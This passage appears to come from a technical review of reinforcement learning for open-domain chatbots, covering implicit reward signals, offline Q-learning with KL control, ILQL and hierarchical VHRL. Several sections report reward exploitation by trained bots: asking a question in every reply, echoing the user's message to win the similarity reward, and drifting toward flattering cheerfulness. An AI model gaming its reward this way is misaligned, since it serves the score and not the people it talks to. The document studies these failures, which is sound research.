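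The researchers measured sentiment, laughter, questions, the similarity between the two sides' messages and the number of words the user wrote. They then fitted a linear regression from these measures to people's ratings, leaving out one bot each time. To score that bot without users, they had it talk to itself for 100 conversations of 10 turns and applied the regression to its lines. The average scores correlated above 0.7 with people's ratings of quality, while earlier automatic measures stayed below 0.5.

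This correlation is less impressive than it looks because it covers only 12 bots. Six had learned from film dialogue and six from Reddit, and people liked the Reddit bots better almost without exception. Which data a bot had learned from, by itself, has a correlation of 0.83 with the bot's average quality rating. A score could therefore pass 0.7 by separating the two groups, even if it couldn't tell a good Reddit bot from a bad one.

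Ghandeharioun and colleagues meant the score for evaluation and warned against training on it directly. In self-play, a bot that merely asks questions or copies the tone of the previous line could lose variety and get worse ratings. If the score were used for training, they suggested computing it on conversations with a fixed partner or adding a discriminator to keep the language realistic.

### Seven signals and their weights

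The same group then trained on the parts of the score. In the 2019 paper, Jaques and colleagues gave the bot a reward for each utterance, made up of seven signals:

| Signal | Definition | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Weighted sum of 64 emoji probabilities for the user's reply | 0.142 |
| Sentiment transition | Whether the user's most positive moment came after the most negative one | 0.142 |
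| Conversation length | γ^(N−n)·N for utterance n in a conversation of length N | 0.120 |
| Words elicited | Number of words in the user's reply | 0.148 |
| Laughter | Number of times "ha" occurs in the user's reply | 0.153 |
| Semantic similarity | Closeness of the user's message and the bot's reply as sentence vectors | 0.138 |
| Questions | 0.5 for a question word such as "how" or "why", and 0.5 more for a question mark | 0.157 |

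The sentiment signal uses DeepMoji, a network trained on Twitter messages to predict which of 64 common emoji a message would contain. If p_k(x) is the probability it gives to emoji k for message x, then

$$\text{sentiment}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{64} w_k\, p_k(x)$$

The researchers set the weights w_k by hand, giving happier emoji higher weights. For example, with made-up weights of 1 for a heart, 0.5 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a crying face, a message with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for those emoji would score 0.6 + 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.65.

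The seven weights add up to 1 and are nearly equal, but the signals are on very different scales. Suppose the bot asks "What kind of dog do you have?" and the user answers "haha he's a huge lazy poodle". The question adds 0.157 × 1 = 0.16 to the reward, the two "ha"s add 0.31, and the six words add 0.89. Unless the program rescales the signals first, long answers dominate the reward. The laughter count may also be too high, because "what", "that" and "have" would each add to it if the program counts "ha" inside other words.

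The length reward has a stranger problem. The formula divides credit for a long conversation among its utterances, with more for the later ones. With γ = 0.5, the discount factor the researchers used in training, a conversation of length 4 gives its first three utterances

$$0.5^3 \times 4 = 0.5, \qquad 0.5^2 \times 4 = 1, \qquad 0.5 \times 4 = 2$$

and the last, if the formula covers it, gets 4. In a conversation of length 8, the first utterance gets 0.5⁷ × 8 = 0.06. An opening line therefore earns less if it leads to a longer conversation, and the most credit goes to what the bot said just before the user left. With γ = 0.95 the opening line would earn 3.4 in the short conversation and 5.6 in the long one, as intended. Later rewards cannot make up the difference, given the steep per-token discount in training.

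### Bot rewards and user rewards

The question signal is a bot reward, computed from the model's own words. Any sentence with "what" and a question mark gets the maximum reward, regardless of the user. A model can learn to produce such sentences every time, and one bot trained without KL control did ask a question in every reply. Jaques and colleagues called this reward "easily exploitable by the agent itself".

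Sentiment, laughter, words elicited and the two signals computed over the whole conversation are user rewards, since they depend on what the person does next. A bot cannot write the user's responses, so these rewards are harder to exploit. They are also harder to learn from, because they are available only for replies that somebody answered. The 2019 training data contained 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply, and the researchers suspected that this was too few for a bot to learn how to draw out long answers.

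Semantic similarity falls in between. The 2019 paper counts it among the human signals, but a bot can score perfectly by repeating the user's message, which it has already seen when it replies. HappyBot's reward is also vulnerable. A fixed network estimates the user's reaction from the bot's words, so training could find replies that score well but don't please users.

Rewards based on user responses can still go wrong, because people react to flattery. All the bots trained on the 2019 signals became more cheerful and supportive, most of all the one trained only on laughter. The researchers had not directly rewarded supportive phrases, and wrote lists of them afterwards to measure the change.

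### Checking the signals against votes

Jaques and colleagues chose the 2019 signals mostly from psychology, where researchers had linked laughter to solidarity and questions to good listening. In 2020 they tested whether such signals were related to what their own users liked. They compared the average values of 30 candidate rewards for replies that users had upvoted, downvoted or not voted on. The votes were too rare to train a network with tens of millions of parameters, but comparing averages takes far less data.

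Upvoted replies scored higher on two user rewards, sentiment and laughter. They also scored higher on the bot's own sentiment and laughter, lack of repetition within a reply or across the conversation, and two measures of similarity to the user's message. They did not score higher on conversation length or on specificity, which measures how rare the words in a reply are.

The new reward gave a weight of 0.15 to each of the two repetition signals and the two similarity signals, and 0.10 each to user sentiment, user laughter, bot sentiment and questions. These signals don't exactly match the results of the vote check. The reward includes questions, which the paper doesn't list among the bot signals that track votes, and leaves out the bot's laughter, which the paper does list.

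The new weights also made the reward depend less on how users reacted. In 2019, about 70% of the weight was on signals that depended on the user's reaction. In 2020 it was 20%, with 50% on the bot's own words and 30% on similarity. The researchers had set out to learn from how people respond, but the check led them to a reward that a program could mostly compute without any response.

The check probably underestimated conversation length as a reward signal. Users vote on single replies, and upvoted and downvoted replies can come from the same conversation, so its length can hardly distinguish them. The γ^(N−n) factor makes this worse by giving the highest value to the last replies, which may include the one that made the user quit. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared whole conversations, they found that people talked longer in the ones they rated higher.

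Goodhart's law applies to the vote check as well. People may upvote replies that happen to resemble their own message because those replies are on topic, but a bot that repeats everything they say is not on topic in any useful sense.

### What sentiment and length mistake for satisfaction

A sentiment score measures the tone of a message, which often depends on the subject. People will sound sad when describing a bereavement and happy when describing a holiday, however well or badly the chatbot responds. A bot trained to maximise user sentiment is therefore rewarded for steering conversations towards holidays. The sentiment transition signal corrects for some of this by rewarding conversations that start sad and end happier, but it doesn't reward conversations that stay sad, which may be what a person needs.

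Polite people thank chatbots that have not helped them, and "haha" can mean that a reply was absurd. Hancock and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training their classifier on ratings of the chatbot's replies, so that a neutral user message such as "What are you talking about?" could count as a complaint. This method needs some explicit ratings to start with, but 1,000 examples were enough to reach an F1 of 0.84.

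Conversation length reflects more than enjoyment, since people may also keep typing because they are confused or lonely or, in the MIT experiments, because the task required it. Many of the people in those experiments were paid crowd workers who had to complete at least three turns before they could rate a bot. Participants in the 2019 self-play study averaged 5.43 responses per conversation, so more than half of a typical conversation was required.

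## Learning offline from recorded conversations (2019–2020)

Jaques and colleagues trained a chatbot on recorded conversations, scoring replies by how users reacted to them. The chatbot did not learn while talking to people, who tried it only after training had finished. In this approach, called offline or batch reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed set of recorded interactions and cannot try a reply to see what happens. The researchers published a first study in 2019 and a larger one in 2020, and named their method Way Off-Policy learning.

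### Why the chatbots did not learn live

A chatbot that learns from strangers in real time can learn abuse from them. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, and withdrew it within about a day because it was posting offensive messages that users had encouraged. Microsoft apologized for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Developers who train a bot on recorded conversations can clean the data first and test the trained bot in conversation before releasing it. In 2020 Jaques and colleagues removed profanities, one-character messages and invalid inputs from their data, which reduced it from 46,061 pairs of user messages and bot replies to 45,179.

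Because researchers can rescore recorded conversations under any new reward, Jaques and colleagues could also train separate bots on single reward signals and compare them. Each bot took about 30 minutes to train on one graphics card, compared with about six hours for the pretrained model.

The recordings came from more than 40 chatbots with different designs and training data. None was the bot the researchers wanted to train, so they could not use plain REINFORCE, whose estimate is correct only for replies sampled from the model being trained. Kandasamy, Bachrach and colleagues (2017), in *Batch Policy Gradient Methods for Improving Neural Conversation Models*, had faced the same problem with a restaurant chatbot that learned from scored replies. Like MILABOT's developers, they corrected each update by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's. In text, each word has its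 own ratio, and these are multiplied together. Over 20 words, a ratio of 1.2 per word grows to 38, and a ratio of 0.8 shrinks to 0.01. Kandasamy and colleagues reduced this variation by mixing in an estimate of the average future reward.

They decided against Q-learning because, with so many states and words, estimating the value of every action would take a vast number of samples. Jaques and colleagues chose it anyway because in principle it can learn without such ratios from data that any policy produced.

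### The value of the next word

For a chatbot that chooses one token at a time, Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect after choosing token a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. For every recorded token, training moves the estimate towards a target:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_T(s_{t+1}, a')$$

Q_T is a copy of the network that changes more slowly. Within a reply, the next state is the same conversation with one more token. After the last token, the user answers. To calculate the target, the program computes the reward from that answer and adds the answer to the next state, where it looks for the best first word of the bot's next line.

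Suppose the user's answer gets a reward of 0.6 and the best first word of the next line has an estimated value of 0.4. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.5, the target for the last token is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. If the recorded words also have the highest estimates, the target is 0.4 for the token before it and 0.2 for the one before that.

### Estimates for words that nobody recorded

The maximum in the target is taken over all 20,000 tokens in the vocabulary, but almost every state in the data has only one recorded next token, because conversation histories are nearly all different. The network also estimates values for the other 19,999 tokens, and nothing in the data corrects those estimates.

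In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error. They trained pairs of programs to move a simulated hopping robot. One program controlled the robot while the other learned from the same data with the same algorithm. The second program did much worse in every trial. When they trained a program on recordings of an expert, it soon chose moves that the expert never made, because it had badly overestimated their value.

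The maximum favours overestimates, and the bias grows with the size of the vocabulary. If all 20,000 tokens are really worth 0 and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the largest estimate will be about 4. With eight actions, a typical number in a video game, it would be about 1.4.

The error also accumulates from token to token. A target that is 4 too high becomes part of the previous token's value, and taking the maximum there adds another 4. If every step adds new errors, the estimates end up too high by 4γ/(1 − γ), which is 4 when γ is 0.5 and 396 when γ is 0.99. A low γ keeps the inflation small, but the program still picks whichever word has the largest upward error.

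A program that learns from live conversations corrects such mistakes, because it tries the overrated action, gets a poor reward and lowers its estimate. Overestimation even helps it explore. A program learning offline never tries the action, so its estimate stays wrong.

### Four ways to limit the damage

Jaques and colleagues used ordinary Q-learning on the recordings as their baseline, called Batch Q. All the bots started from the same pretrained chatbot, a version of VHRED, the network that draws a random hidden code for each reply.

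The first safeguard makes the estimates pessimistic. The researchers ran the target network five times with dropout, a training technique that switches off different random parts of the network on each run, and took the lowest of the five values for each token. If the five errors were independent, the largest of the 20,000 estimates in the example would fall from about 4 to about 1.2. In practice the five runs share the same weights and therefore part of their error, which taking the minimum cannot remove.

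The second method limits which words the program may consider. In Fujimoto and colleagues' batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), one network suggests actions like those in the data, another adjusts them slightly, and the program takes the suggestion with the highest value. A word cannot be adjusted slightly, so Jaques and colleagues dropped that step and called the result discrete BCQ (DBCQ). The pretrained chatbot suggested the words. If it suggested ten at a time, the largest of ten errors would average about 1.5.

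KL control leaves every word available but adds the logarithm of its probability under the prior to its value. A word of average probability, 1 in 20,000, then starts at −9.9. Even if its value is overestimated by 4, it stays far below a word with a probability of 0.2, which starts at −1.6. Errors can still affect the choice between words that are likely under the prior, but they rarely lift an unlikely word above a likely one. The researchers tested the Q and Ψ versions from the melody experiments.

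The Ψ version also solves a problem that Li and colleagues raised in 2016, that an imitation model's outputs are on the wrong scale to serve as Q-values. If every reward is zero, the pretrained log-probabilities already satisfy the Ψ recursion exactly, because the probabilities in the next state add up to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Training therefore starts from the correct solution for zero reward and has to learn only the effect of the reward.

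The researchers also tried model averaging, which Fujimoto had suggested. It replaces the single prior with a weighted average of the probabilities from several pretrained chatbots.

Jaques and colleagues tested their method on two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed arm, with 50 trials for each setting. It beat Batch Q, DBCQ, imitation and the program that had produced the data. When the data came only from a fully trained program, Batch Q failed to learn, as it had in the robot experiment, because such a program makes few bad moves and most of them are therefore missing from the data. Balancing the pole requires choosing between only two actions, so success on that problem is weak evidence that the method can choose well among 20,000.

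### What the first bots said

Ninety people gave 718 ratings of bots trained on 14,232 pairs in 2019. They rated each bot from 1 to 7 on five scales, so totals range from 5 to 35. The researchers left the pretrained chatbot out of the table of ratings in their first paper, but included it when they published the ratings again in 2020.

| 2019 | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relatedness | Empathy | Total |
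|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no reinforcement learning | 3.11 | 4.34 | 4.66 | 3.02 | 3.45 | 18.59 |
| Batch Q | 1.87 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 1.91 | 2.58 | 11.91 |
| Batch Q, lowest of five | 1.85 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 1.98 | 2.34 | 11.07 |
| DBCQ | 1.64 | 1.87 | 3.13 | 1.84 | 2.09 | 10.58 |
| KL control, Q | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.42 | 2.38 | 2.56 | 13.98 |
| KL control, Ψ | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.82 | 2.31 | 3.47 | 14.67 |

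(The printed total for Batch Q is a mistake, since its five scores add up to 10.92.)

The Batch Q bot asked a question in every reply and always used the maximum length of 30 tokens, producing near-nonsense such as "where did you say to me?" and "you are so good for you". Jaques and colleagues treat both behaviors as reward exploitation. The questions clearly exploited the reward, but neither study rewarded the bot for long replies, so the length more likely came from bad value estimates.

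The KL-control bot's replies stayed readable. It greeted a user by wishing them a great day, and when thanked, it said it was excited to meet new people. This is pleasant but has little to do with what the user said, and the bot scored low on relatedness.

DBCQ came last, although it could use only words that the pretrained chatbot had suggested. The researchers explain that its value network had no information about the prior and drifted away from normal language during training, so its values for ordinary words became meaningless and choosing the highest one was close to choosing at random. This fits the ratings, where DBCQ scored 3.13 for diversity but only 1.87 for fluency. The missing adjustment step may also have mattered. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) introduced another discrete version of BCQ that beat all earlier methods on Atari games, so discrete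 BCQ may be better than its result in these chats suggests.

### More data, and the same gap

For the 2020 study, the researchers had about three times as many pairs and used the new reward with eight signals. They hired 80 people, who gave 600 ratings after at least six turns with each bot. The last two columns are z-scores (distance from an average in standard deviations), the first for upvotes and downvotes and the second for the reward computed from users' reactions.

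| 2020 | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Total | Votes | User reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no reinforcement learning | 2.65 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 16.03 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Batch Q | 1.30 | 2.85 | 1.15 | 8.70 | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| Batch Q, lowest of five | 1.53 | 2.15 | 1.60 | 9.38 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| DBCQ | 1.80 | 1.49 | 3.22 | 10.17 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| KL control, Q | 2.23 | 2.88 | 2.65 | 12.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
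| KL control, Ψ | 1.98 | 2.73 | 2.30 | 11.30 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

KL control again beat the other offline methods, and the difference in total scores was statistically significant. There is little sign that pessimism alone helped. Jaques and colleagues write that it modestly improved fluency, but in their table fluency fell from 2.85 to 2.15. The total score rose by 0.68, which is less than the uncertainty of either score.

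The KL-control bots also learned the behavior they were rewarded for. A bot trained to sound positive sounded more positive than both the pretrained chatbot and a bot that had learned the same quality through an extra term in supervised training. Users laughed more and wrote more positive messages when talking with the KL-control bots than with the pretrained chatbot or the other offline bots.

But people preferred the pretrained chatbot. Its total score was 3.85 points higher than that of the best KL-control bot, well outside the margin of error, and users gave it more upvotes relative to downvotes. More than a third of the gap came from diversity, on which the pretrained chatbot scored 4.05 and the KL-control bot 2.65. All the bots trained by reinforcement learning repeated themselves more than the pretrained one, both within a reply and across the conversation. The Ψ bot drew the best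 reactions from users, with a z-score of 0.25 compared with −0.04 for the pretrained chatbot, but its total score was lower.

### One reward at a time

The researchers then trained eight bots by the Ψ version with five dropout runs, each on a single signal.

| Reward (2020) | Diversity | Empathy | Total | User reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low repetition | 2.95 | 3.65 | 15.48 | 0.05 |
| Words shared with the user's message | 2.98 | 3.08 | 14.60 | −0.18 |
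| Votes | 2.88 | 3.30 | 14.53 | −0.07 |
| User sentiment | 2.90 | 3.23 | 14.40 | 0.05 |
| User laughter | 3.05 | 3.08 | 14.28 | 0.01 |
| Bot questions | 2.63 | 2.70 | 14.05 | 0.09 |
| Meaning similar to the user's message | 2.38 | 2.75 | 12.85 | −0.11 |
| Bot sentiment | 1.88 | 3.20 | 12.05 | 0.14 |

The bot with a reward for low repetition did best, mostly because of its empathy score, but its diversity score was far below the pretrained chatbot's 4.05 and slightly below that of the bot trained on laughter. The bot trained on its own cheerfulness drew the most positive reactions of the eight bots but got the lowest total, with almost no diversity.

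Jaques and colleagues conclude from this comparison that implicit signals work better than votes. In the 2020 totals, however, the bot trained on votes scored slightly above the bots trained on user sentiment and laughter. The researchers cite user sentiment's score for quality, which was the highest at 2.60 against 2.53 for votes, but each of those scores is uncertain by about 0.5. The 2019 ratings support their conclusion better, with 15.40 for user sentiment and 13.00 for votes. Even that difference is only just larger than the margin of error, and it tends to be overstated because user sentiment was the best of eight signals.

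The low-repetition bot's 15.48 is close enough to the pretrained chatbot's 16.03 that the two might be equally good. It's also unclear whether the same people rated both. Each person rated seven or eight bots, and each bot in the tables has 40 ratings, so half of the raters may have seen the single-reward bots and the other half the rest. A difference in raters could also explain why nearly all the single-reward bots scored higher than the bots trained on all eight signals together, whereas in 2019 the bot trained on the combined reward beat six of the eight single-reward bots.

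### Why the trained bots were worse company

Jaques and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that, with so few recordings to learn from, the bots narrowed their replies to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. The other is that the signals do not cover everything that makes a good conversation.

If the first explanation is right, more data should narrow the gap. The data tripled between the two studies, and the gap between the pretrained chatbot and the best KL-control bot went from 3.92 points to 3.85. This comparison is loose because the studies used different rewards, different raters and slightly different versions of the pretrained chatbot. Also, 45,000 pairs is still very little for a network with 77 million parameters. But the result does not support the idea that a lack of data was the main obstacle.

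The second explanation fits the results better, since the bots raised the signals and people still liked them less. The KL penalty could not prevent this, because it does little to stop a policy from repeating a few likely replies. With a very large c, KL control gives back the pretrained chatbot, which people preferred, so c = 2 was probably too small for these rewards. Nothing in the ratings suggests that any other value would have beaten the pretrained chatbot.

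The discount factor was probably a third cause. It was 0.5 per token, so feedback after the current reply had almost no effect on training. The bot got almost no credit for a question that improved the conversation two turns later, even though Jaques and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the only option for maximising user feedback over a whole conversation.

The experiment showed that developers can use recorded conversations to change a specific behaviour of a finished chatbot without making it incoherent. The researchers didn't find a reward that made people want to talk to the bot more, but they point out that some applications need a bot that is polite or positive even if users find it somewhat duller.

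### Later offline methods

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, removed the maximum over unrecorded words. Their method, ILQL, trains two sets of estimates. Q(h, a) is the value of token a after the text h, and V(h) is the value of the text itself. The target for Q uses V in place of the maximum, and V learns only from the values of tokens that occur in the recordings. To make V resemble the best recorded choice instead of the average one, training minimises

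$$L = \big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u < 0)\big|\, u^2, \qquad u = Q(h, a) - V(h)$$

When τ is above 0.5, the loss penalizes an estimate of V that is too low more than one that is too high. If two continuations worth 0 and 1 occur equally often in the recordings, V settles at 0.5 for τ = 0.5 and at 0.9 for τ = 0.9. A second term in the loss lowers the values of tokens that do not occur in the data.

ILQL does not train a new chatbot. It takes a model fine-tuned by imitation, π_β, and adjusts its probabilities as it writes:

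$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid h)\, e^{\beta\,(Q(h,a) - V(h))}$$

This has the same form as the best policy under KL control, with β in place of 1/c, but developers can change β after training. Snell and colleagues asked 41 people to compare sets of comments generated with β = 4 and β = 32, who judged the β = 4 set more diverse in 282 of 289 comparisons.

The main test used the picture-guessing game from Das and colleagues, where a bot asks questions until a program can identify a hidden picture. The bot lost one point for each turn and two for each question that got a plain "yes" or "no". The human data contain many such questions, so a bot that imitates them scores badly.

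| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.57 |
| ILQL with τ = 0.5 (average instead of best choice) | −5.91 |
| Imitation of the best-scoring dialogues only | −7.48 |
| Ψ-learning, after Jaques and colleagues | −10.05 |
| Imitation of all dialogues | −10.85 |

Snell and colleagues found Ψ-learning "highly unstable", and it often produced incomprehensible text. They say more careful tuning might have helped. They also used a discount factor of 0.99, against 0.5 in the chatbot studies, which lets errors build up much further. When the bot lost points only for time, all the methods they reported scored between −5.07 and −5.25, but they did not report Ψ-learning on this reward. The human dialogues were already nearly as good as possible for that goal, so offline learning had little room to improve on them. A simulated partner answered the questions in all these tests.

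Their other experiment, on four million Reddit comments, is closer to open conversation. ILQL, trained with a reward for upvotes, scored 9.83 out of 10 according to a network trained to predict votes, while imitation scored 4.87. Human raters could not confirm this improvement. Snell and colleagues explain that many of the comments, regardless of method, were short phrases such as "Yes" or "Thank you", which are hard to judge without the surrounding discussion. Generic responses seem to have persisted despite the change of algorithm. At the highest β, the comments shared almost no wording with what people had written.

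Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, tested offline methods on customer service and booking dialogues. The reward was 1 if a reply was close enough in meaning to the human agent's reply, and 0 otherwise. These methods raised the average reward by 1.5% to 5% over imitation, depending on the dataset. ILQL was more useful for ranking the imitation model's replies than for writing its own. The main advantage of Q-learning is that it can join the good opening of one recording to the good ending of another, but this works only if both recordings pass through the same state, which they suspected does not happen in generated dialogue.

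Researchers still disagree about whether these estimates are worth using. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) avoids offline Q-learning for dialogue because of extrapolation error and diverging values, and instead uses supervised learning on recorded conversations. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats ILQL as one of two popular approaches. The other fits Q directly to the rewards that followed each recorded action, so its target contains no maximum that could inflate it. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) also learns values from users' behaviour, but estimates several observed behaviours separately, whereas Jaques and colleagues added them into one number.

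*DiPS* (2026) applies implicit Q-learning, the method behind ILQL, to conversations that try to persuade people to evacuate in an emergency. At each turn, the program chooses one of several persuasion policies, which determines how to reply. There are far fewer policies than tokens, so recorded conversations can cover a much larger share of the choices.

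## Rewarding whole utterances in open-ended chat (2019)

Developers can write a short list of policies for persuasion, but nobody has one for open-ended conversation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (Saleh, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) instead let the model learn its own utterance-level choices, using a method called variational hierarchical reinforcement learning (VHRL). The paper was released in 2019, soon after the first offline study, and the two shared several authors.

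They shared the earlier objection that word-level training has to spread one reward over many words, and applied it to rewards that depend on several turns, such as "does not repeat itself".

### A manager and a worker

VHRL starts from a pretrained VHRED, the same kind of chatbot as in the offline studies. VHRED consists of three recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and keep a running summary. The encoder reads the words of the latest line. The context network updates only once per line and summarises the conversation in a vector h. From h, the model computes the mean μ and variance Σ of a Gaussian distribution over codes of 600 numbers. It draws a code z from this distribution, and the decoder writes the reply from h and z together:

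$$z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad u_{t+1} \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid z_t, s_t)$$

Saleh and colleagues treat the code as the action of a "manager", which decides what kind of reply to give, and the words as the actions of a "worker". Both learn by REINFORCE, through one loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\Big(\alpha\, R^m_t \ln p(z_t \mid s_t) + \beta\, R^w_t \ln \pi(a_t \mid z_t, s_t)\Big)$$

Here s_t is the conversation so far, a_t is the reply, R^m and R^w are the returns of the manager and the worker, and α and β set how strongly each level learns. Saleh and colleagues gave both levels the same reward for simplicity, but the rewards could differ, for instance with only the manager judged on the whole conversation.

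The manager's term moves the Gaussian towards codes that earned positive returns. For one of the 600 numbers, the gradient of ln p(z) with respect to the mean is (z − μ)/σ². Suppose the mean is 0.2, the variance is 1, and the model draws 0.9. With a return of 1.5 and a step size of 0.1, the mean rises by 0.1 × 1.5 × 0.7 = 0.105, to 0.305. With a return of −1.5, it falls to 0.095. Negative returns are common because the program subtracts the average from every reward and divides by the standard deviation, which has much the same effect as a baseline.

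The worker's term is ordinary word-level REINFORCE, so training also updates the decoder. Zhao and colleagues had kept their decoder fixed to protect its language, but Saleh and colleagues trained all parts jointly, and the decoder's gradient also updates the context network and the encoder. They argued that a good policy over such a high-dimensional continuous code is hard to learn without a signal from the decoder. Their loss has no KL penalty or other term to keep the decoder close to its pretrained version.

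For practice, the model talked to a frozen copy of itself, starting from an opening line taken from the training data. Each side had three turns, for a total of seven lines including the opening. Longer conversations tended to degenerate and wander off the subject.

### Five rewards that need no human

| Reward | How the program computes it | Weight when combined |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | DeepMoji's emoji score for the bot's own line | 0.15 |
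| Questions | Positive if the line has both a question word and a question mark | 0.25 |
| Low repetition | Penalty for words the bot used in earlier turns, ignoring question words and very common words | 0.50 |
| Similarity | Cosine between the sentence vectors of the user's line and the reply | 0.05 |
| Low toxicity | Penalty equal to a classifier's probability that the line is toxic | 0.05 |

None of these rewards measures a person's reaction, because the "user" in training is a copy of the bot. Four of the five depend only on the bot's own words. The toxicity classifier was trained on 160,000 online comments labeled for insults, threats, obscenity and identity hate. Saleh and colleagues believed they were the first to use reinforcement learning to make an open-domain chatbot less toxic.

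For each reward, Saleh and colleagues trained one bot with VHRL and another with word-level REINFORCE. Both methods raised sentiment and lowered toxicity equally well, while VHRL did better on repetition and similarity. Their explanation is that a model can sound more cheerful by making "great" more probable everywhere, and less toxic by making swear words less probable, but whether a word is repetitive depends on the conversation. "Pizza" is fine the first time and a repeat two turns later, so the same word can be rewarded in one conversation and penalised in another. In VHRL, the model chooses the code once per utterance, after summarising the conversation, which suits this kind of reward better. The explanation fits the four learning curves, but they did not test it separately.

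On the question reward, word-level REINFORCE scored higher than VHRL, because it had learned to ask one question over and over. People who talked to the bots noticed. In the table, "sum" adds up the ratings for quality, fluency, diversity and relatedness, each from 1 to 7. (The totals printed in the paper are 1.2 to 1.6 points lower than these sums.)

| Reward | Words only: quality | Words only: sum | VHRL: quality | VHRL: sum |
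|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 2.71 | 13.50 | 2.51 | 12.32 |
| Sentiment | 2.80 | 13.68 | 2.72 | 13.84 |
| Low toxicity | 2.71 | 13.44 | 2.76 | 14.32 |
| Low repetition | 2.74 | 13.34 | 3.00 | 14.64 |
| Questions | 2.39 | 11.23 | 3.27 | 15.48 |

The same reward produced both the worst bot and the best one. The word-level question bot scored 2.45 for diversity, while the VHRL bot scored 4.47. The VHRL bot asked a user what they did for fun, then what they liked to do in life, and then said it was "in the same boat". These results don't show that VHRL resists exploitation, because the VHRL bot also earned less of the reward. It may have been better to talk to because training had pushed it less far toward maximizing that reward.

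By contrast, VHRL learned the similarity reward better than REINFORCE did, but people liked the resulting bot less. It got the lowest rating of all ten bots for relating to what the user had said, which the reward was meant to improve. When a user in one sample conversation asked about its hobbies, the bot said it liked to play video games "too", although the user had not mentioned any.

### Fewer swear words

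To check that the lower toxicity score reflected less toxic language, Saleh and colleagues counted swear words, which the training had not directly rewarded or penalised. They had each model reply to 10,000 messages from the test data. The untuned model swore in 1.5% of its replies, and the model trained against the classifier swore less than a third as often.

This result is useful because the untuned model had learned the habit by imitating people on Reddit, and more imitation of the same data would not have removed it. But it covers only part of what makes a reply harmful, since the classifier scores the bot's line by itself and could pass a polite reply that agrees with something hateful. In the sample conversation, the bot is harmless mainly because it is confused. When a user called it an idiot, it replied that it was in its sunroom a lot and that this was a big deal to it.

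### All five rewards together

Saleh and colleagues then trained on the weighted sum of the five rewards, reasoning that partly conflicting goals are harder to exploit. A bot that asks the same question every time now loses reward for repetition, which has half the weight. For their evaluations, they recruited 100 crowd workers, who talked to each bot for at least three turns and could continue as long as they liked.

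| | Quality | Diversity | Total | Chat length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline Ψ model | 2.17 | 3.13 | 11.17 | 11.44 |
| VHRL, levels trained separately | 2.46 | 3.61 | 12.24 | 12.14 |
| Transformer, no reinforcement learning | 2.62 | 3.23 | 12.36 | 11.28 |
| Word-level REINFORCE | 2.89 | 3.67 | 13.84 | 11.60 |
| Untuned VHRED | 2.84 | 4.43 | 14.27 | 10.94 |
| VHRL | 2.91 | 4.26 | 14.49 | 12.84 |

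Saleh and colleagues conclude that VHRL improved both people's ratings and the five measures. Ratings rose by 0.22 points on a scale from 4 to 28, and the paper reports no margins of error. In the first offline study, run on the same website, a bot's total over five scales had a margin of 1.4 to 2 points with about 50 ratings. Even if all 100 workers had rated every bot here, the margin on four scales would be around one point, so the difference is too small to show that VHRL did better than the model it started from. The untuned model scored higher on diversity.

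The longer chats are weaker evidence for VHRL than they appear. People talked to the VHRL bot for 17% longer than to the untuned one, which Saleh and colleagues took as a sign of engagement. But in the single-reward study, the bot that kept asking the same question had both the longest chats (12.98) and the lowest ratings. Questions may also explain some of the VHRL bot's longer chats, since people tend to answer them and a quarter of the combined reward was for asking them.

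Finding no difference was still progress, because people in the offline studies had preferred the pretrained chatbot to the trained ones by almost four points. Here, reinforcement learning changed the bot's behaviour without a measurable loss. Part of the reason may be that half the reward discouraged repetition, the fault that had hurt the offline bots most. Self-play also let the model try out its own replies, while the Ψ model could learn only from recordings. Still, no bot in either study reached the middle of the quality scale.

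The Transformer, an architecture without recurrent networks, did worse than VHRED. Saleh and colleagues attributed this to VHRED's explicit update at every turn and found that the Transformer tended to produce monologues. Both models were small and were trained on only 109,000 conversations.

In the version of VHRL with separate levels, training alternated between manager and worker, and the worker's gradient did not reach the manager. This version scored 12.24, two points below the untuned model, so joint training clearly mattered for VHRL. But the result is not evidence against a frozen decoder like the one in the bargaining experiments, because the decoder in this version still changed in response to the reward, and nobody tested keeping it fixed.

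### The same idea with large language models

In their conference slides, Saleh and colleagues asked whether proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy, would work better than REINFORCE. Researchers who later applied utterance-level training to large language models used newer algorithms, but they still disagreed about whether the reward should change the language model itself.

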